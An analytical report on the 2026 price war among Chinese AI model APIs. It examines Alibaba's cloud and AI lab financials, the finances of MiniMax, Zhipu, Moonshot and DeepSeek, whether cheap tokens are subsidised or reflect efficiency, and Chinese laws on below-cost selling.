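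Huxiu describes a developer in Dallas who pays about $700 a month for AI. He spends $500 on Claude and ChatGPT for planning and checking, and $200 on MiniMax, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo, which do about 90% of the tasks. If the Chinese companies halved their prices, he would save $100, but he might not give them any of the remaining work, because he pays the American companies for the hardest tasks.

### Moonshot and Zhipu

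Moonshot's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $300 million in June to nearly $1 billion in September, according to media reports cited by TMTPost. Most of that growth came after the launch of Kimi K3, the most expensive Chinese model. The company aimed to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

This is good evidence that a Chinese company can charge much more and still grow. It doesn't show that Moonshot's customers ignored the price, because K3 was a new and better model, and some of them might have bought more of it at a lower price. It also doesn't show that they used more tokens, because Moonshot could have tripled its revenue by selling the same number at three times the average price. Moonshot's October price cut suggests that it thought price mattered to some customers.

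Zhipu also raised its prices during 2026, but reports that demand rose afterwards rest mostly on forecasts. Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for Zhipu's year-end annualised revenue to $2 billion, and said that a shortage of computing power had been limiting growth. A company with such a shortage can raise its prices without losing sales, because waiting customers replace those who leave.

On OpenCode, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 processed 266 billion tokens in a week in mid-June, and its newer flagship, GLM-5.3, processed 2.6 trillion in the November count, about ten times as many. The June figure may cover only OpenCode Go subscribers, though. Usage of DeepSeek's cheaper model grew about 23-fold between the same two counts. Zhipu sold more tokens at higher prices as the platform grew very quickly, but it lost ground there to DeepSeek.

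## Company finances and the rules on selling below cost

Alibaba could afford to sell Qwen3.8-Flash at a loss for years, but its accounts are too broad to show whether it does. The specialist AI companies have much smaller businesses to support such losses. MiniMax publishes the most detailed figures of these companies, and most of its loss comes from research spending. Chinese law forbids selling below cost to drive out competitors, but the rule would be hard to apply to a model API.

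### Alibaba's results

Alibaba reports its cloud business, which sells the model API, separately from the laboratories that develop the models. The laboratories' segment also includes the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI agent for offices.

| Billion yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
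| AI labs and apps: revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and apps: loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| E-commerce profit | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Capital spending (whole group) | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow (whole group) | −44.7 | −34.5 |

The June figures are from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Most of the September figures are from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), and the e-commerce profit is from Wallstreetcn. Profit here means adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax, amortisation and share-based pay but after depreciation of equipment.

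Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in a year, and the cloud business's profit margin rose from 11.6% to 14.5% in one quarter. In June, Jungco relayed a warning that the price war could reduce cloud companies' margins, but that hasn't happened at Alibaba so far.

AI products made up 49% of the cloud business's recurring revenue from outside customers in the September quarter. Alibaba had put the share at 35% three months earlier, but that was a share of all outside revenue. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) explains that the recurring figure excludes sales of computing equipment. As a share of all outside revenue, AI products made up about 38% in the September quarter, a rise of about 3 percentage points.

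The cloud profit also leaves out most of the cost of developing models. The cloud segment made 8.8 billion yuan, but together the cloud and laboratory segments lost about 1.7 billion, compared with a loss of 8.2 billion in the June quarter. The combined figure understates the API business's profitability because the laboratories' loss includes the cost of running the Qwen app for consumers.

Alibaba's spending on chips and data centres has barely begun to reduce its profit. Accounts spread the cost of equipment over its working life, so most of the 118 billion yuan that Alibaba spent in these two quarters will be deducted from profit in later ones. If the equipment lasts five years, the cost comes to 5.9 billion yuan a quarter, or two thirds of the cloud business's latest profit. The equipment will also bring in revenue, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects it to pay for itself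 within three years. Part of the increase in spending comes from higher prices for chip components, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June. At the average outflow of these two quarters, that money would last about three years, or less than a year and a half if the company repaid its debts first. Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August. Wu expects the company to generate cash again in the second half of 2028. Alibaba therefore has enough money to keep its model prices low, but not to spend at this rate indefinitely.

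### Management's reasons for cheap and open models

At a summit in Dubai in 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, explained why the company publishes its model weights. He said that companies that only develop models find it hard to earn money from open ones, while a company like Alibaba that also sells cloud computing can earn money from its cloud business. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* calls such a company "full-stack" and gives Google as another example.

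Wu made a related argument in March, saying that better models on the API make Alibaba's other services more attractive to customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Neither executive was talking about the price of Qwen3.8-Flash, and Wu's argument was about model quality rather than price.

Management has also described selling models as profitable in itself. In a transcript on the brokerage Futu's website, an Alibaba executive cited the "high margin profile" of model and application services and set a target of 30 billion yuan in annualised revenue from them by year end. On the August results call, transcribed in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, management said that AI products had much higher gross margins than the cloud business as a whole. AI products include rented chips and applications as well as model use,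 so a high average margin doesn't rule out a loss on the cheapest tokens.

In November, Wu kept the 30 billion yuan target, now for the financial year ending in March 2027. According to ITBear's *阿里吴泳铭谈MaaS与新模型节奏 全年ARR目标不变* (2026), Wu said that revenue from model services still depended on new launches, and that Chinese models had come out more slowly than expected over the previous two months. This suggests that price is not the main way to win customers.

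Alibaba may not earn enough from its open models by selling cloud services. In August it wanted to start charging the largest commercial users of these models, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*. Most users would still pay nothing. If Alibaba already earned plenty from the models through its cloud, it would have less reason to risk annoying its biggest users, although it might want both sources of income.

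### What the extra cloud sales would have to earn

A cloud company can gain from selling tokens at a loss if customers then buy enough other services from it. Suppose a customer pays $R$ for tokens that cost $C$ to serve, and because of the cheap tokens also buys $X$ of other cloud services, on which the company earns a margin $g$. The low price pays off if

$$gX > C - R$$

For example, a customer might pay 1,000 yuan a month for tokens that cost 1,500 yuan to serve. At the cloud business's 14.5% margin, Alibaba would need to sell that customer about 3,450 yuan of other services to recover the 500 yuan loss. But that margin is calculated after fixed costs such as management, which rise little with each additional sale. If additional sales earned a 40% margin, 1,250 yuan of them would be enough.

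Only sales that wouldn't have happened otherwise count towards $X$. Using Qwen3.8-Flash may not lead a car maker to buy more storage if it already keeps its data on Alibaba Cloud.

Once Alibaba has trained a model, publishing the weights for free costs it almost nothing, and customers who run the model on Alibaba's servers pay to rent them. Customers can just as easily rent servers from another company, so Alibaba gains only if its own cloud runs Qwen models better or more cheaply, or if customers prefer to buy everything in one place.

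### Why the accounts can't settle it

Qwen3.8-Flash is probably far too small a part of Alibaba's cloud business for a loss on it to show in the cloud results. Suppose it processed 18 trillion tokens a day, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Flash did on OpenCode at its peak in August. At 0.143 yuan per million tokens, the price for the agent mix used earlier, it would bring in about 235 million yuan a quarter, or 0.4% of cloud revenue. Even if the tokens cost twice as much to serve as customers paid, the loss would lower the cloud margin by only 0.4 percentage points, a small fraction of the margin's rise in the September quarter.

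The rise in the margin is weak evidence that cheap models are profitable, because other things raised it. Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, credited "pricing optimisation", easier supply and larger scale, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the November call. *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek*, a June article in TMTPost (钛媒体), reports that Alibaba raised the price of AI computing and storage by 5% to 34% in March because hardware had become more expensive. The largest increase was for renting one of Alibaba's own AI chips, while Alibaba charged little for tokens.

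The cloud business's reported margin also depends on what it charges other parts of Alibaba. Outside customers paid for about 47 billion of the 61 billion yuan of cloud revenue, and other parts of Alibaba paid for the remaining 14 billion. If the cloud business charged them 10% less, its profit would fall by 1.4 billion yuan, or 16%, and theirs would rise by 1.4 billion, so Alibaba's total profit would not change.

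The chips behind the API are the main uncertainty in estimating the serving cost. On the November call, Wu said that Model Studio, the service through which Alibaba sells its models, already runs some of them on Chinese-made chips, and that designing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of computing. Wu gave no cost per token. By February Alibaba had shipped 470,000 of its own AI chips, over 60% of them for use by outside customers. It evidently has a large supply, but how efficiently these chips run Qwen3.8-Flash is unknown.

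### MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek

MiniMax and Zhipu don't have an online shopping business to pay for their research. TMTPost reported that MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, had revenue of $117 million in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted net loss was $293 million.

| | Period | Revenue | Adjusted loss | Loss per unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
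| MiniMax | 2025 | 537 million yuan | about 1.7 billion yuan | 3.2 |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | $117 million | $293 million | 2.5 |
| Zhipu | 2025 | 724 million yuan | 3.18 billion yuan | 4.4 |
| Alibaba's AI labs and apps | July–September 2026 | 4.4 billion yuan | 10.5 billion yuan | 2.4 |

Relative to revenue, Alibaba's laboratories and apps lose about as much as MiniMax does. But Alibaba's e-commerce business earned almost four times what the laboratories and apps lost in the same quarter, while MiniMax has to raise money from investors to cover its losses. Alibaba also reports its API revenue under cloud, which makes the laboratories' losses look larger relative to revenue than they would if the laboratories were a separate company.

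These losses don't show that either specialist sells its API for less than it costs to serve. MiniMax's gross margin was 17.8%, so delivering its products cost about $96 million and left a gross profit of $21 million. It spent $297 million on research, and without that spending it would have made a small profit. A company in this position loses money because it is building its next model, and it would lose more if it stopped selling the current one.

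A positive gross margin doesn't prove that a company sells its tokens above cost, because the margin is an average across products. MiniMax earns just over 60% of its revenue from its API platform and business services, and most of the rest presumably comes from consumer apps. Assuming a share of exactly 60%, the platform's margin would be about 30% if the apps broke even, and about 3% if the apps had a 40% margin. If the apps' margin were above about 45%, the platform would be losing money. The figures also end in June, before the release of the low-priced M3.1 Flash.

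Zhipu lost 4.40 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2025, but that includes research spending, so it can't be compared with MiniMax's gross margin. Zhipu's chief executive explained the company's three price rises in terms of "normal commercial value", while 钛媒体 said more bluntly that the cost of computing had forced Zhipu and others to charge more. It noted that an extra user costs almost nothing in most internet businesses, while every request to a model uses chips and power. Both explanations could be true, since a company that can't cover its costs is likely to describe a higher price as normal.

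DeepSeek has found a different way to pay for low prices, by raising money from investors. According to TMTPost, its second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The amount raised is almost as much as Alibaba's capital spending over the two quarters in the table. State-owned investors' share rose from 2% in the first round to 27%, and the new shareholders include the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. With this much money behind DeepSeek, rivals would struggle to drive it out of the market by charging less.

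DeepSeek's revenue may cover its serving costs. In October it published DeepInfer, its software for running models, and said that each chip brings in $38 an hour at off-peak prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that an Nvidia B300 costs $2.26 an hour to own, so DeepSeek would have a large margin even if its chips cost much more than that.

The $38 is hard to reconcile with agent use, however. At DeepSeek's off-peak price for the agent mix, a chip would have to process about five times as many tokens as SemiAnalysis's figures imply for a B300. DeepSeek's customers may get fewer cache hits than in that mix, or the $38 may be a best case. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and its prospectus should include the first full accounts.

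### Squeezing rivals or passing on savings

Alibaba's low prices could be an attempt to weaken its smaller rivals. It can subsidize cheap tokens with profits from its shopping business, while MiniMax and Zhipu depend on selling models and have to match its prices or lose customers. If they ran out of money for research, Alibaba could later charge more. Alibaba also seems to have based the launch price of Qwen3.8-Flash on DeepSeek's, which would mean it was at least targeting that competitor.

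But smaller companies have often cut prices first or further. DeepSeek started the price war in 2024, and Zhipu's launch offer undercut Qwen3.8-Flash in its first week. Moonshot, which also specialises in models, more than tripled its revenue in three months while charging the highest price in China. Alibaba would also find it hard to profit later from a squeeze, because it has published the weights of Flash-Next and other hosts could keep selling the model cheaply. This limit is weaker for newer models such as Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba has kept private.

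Selling tokens at a loss would be especially wasteful when Alibaba could rent out the same scarce chips at the higher prices it introduced in March. Wu expects demand for computing to exceed supply for several years and said chip restrictions might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term data-centre target.

The other possibility is that efficient companies are passing on lower costs. The price difference between Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus roughly matches their difference in size, and DeepSeek gave a technical reason for its September cut. This explains the level of Alibaba's price better than it explains the cut on 27 August, since the model didn't become cheaper to run overnight. That cut must have come out of Alibaba's margin, though the margin probably remained comfortable on recent Nvidia chips.

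The effect of a price cut on gross margin depends on whether the cost of serving the model has also fallen. If a company charges 1 yuan for usage that costs 0.60 yuan to serve, its gross margin is 40%. If it cuts the price to 0.80 yuan because the cost has fallen to 0.48 yuan, the margin is still 40%. If the cost hasn't changed, the margin drops to 25%, and at any price below 0.60 yuan the company loses money on every sale.

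Alibaba could largely settle whether efficiency or subsidy explains its low prices by publishing several quarters of gross margins for its model API, separately from chip rental and applications. A steady margin while prices fell would support the efficiency explanation. A negative margin would show a subsidy, but its purpose might be to sell more cloud services rather than to remove competitors. Distinguishing between these motives would require figures on how much more API customers spend on other services after they start using the models. Squeezing out competitors would also involve a later stage in which they left the market and Alibaba's prices rose faster than its costs.

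### Chinese law on selling below cost

China's Price Law, in force since 1998, covers services as well as goods. Article 14 prohibits a company from selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, if this disrupts normal business and harms the state or other companies. A low price is therefore legal unless it is below cost and has that purpose and those effects. Sales to clear perishable, seasonal or surplus goods are exempt.

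In July 2025, the government published a draft amendment as part of its campaign against "involution" (*neijuan*), its term for competition so intense that companies exhaust themselves for little gain. The draft was meant to clarify how regulators identify below-cost selling, and would also stop companies from forcing others to sell below cost. The campaign has concentrated on industries such as solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. Also as part of the campaign, the market regulator summoned Alibaba's delivery service, Ele.me, along with Meituan and JD.com, over their discounts the same month.

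The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids online platforms from making the merchants on them sell below cost. This rule would apply if Alibaba forced another developer to sell a model below cost through its platform, but it does not apply to the price Alibaba sets for its own model. The original 1993 law banned companies from selling their own goods below cost to push out competitors, but legislators removed that article in 2017.

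A third law, the Anti-Monopoly Law, bans unjustified below-cost selling by companies that dominate a market. It presumes a company is dominant if it has at least half the market. The research firm Omdia put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1% in 2025, so a regulator would have to prove dominance in some other way. Alibaba's share of model API sales may be quite different.

In their articles on the price war, 钛媒体 and Jungco mention no case of a regulator applying these laws to a model API, though neither was looking for one.

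A regulator that took up such a case would first have to decide what counts as cost. If it counted only chips and power, the price of Qwen3.8-Flash might be above cost on one type of chip and below cost on another. Rules issued under the Price Law in 1999 define cost more broadly, as the seller's own reasonable costs, including administration, finance and sales. If research also counted, MiniMax and Zhipu would be much more likely than Alibaba's cloud business to be selling below cost, although they are the companies that a ban on squeezing out competitors would be expected to protect.
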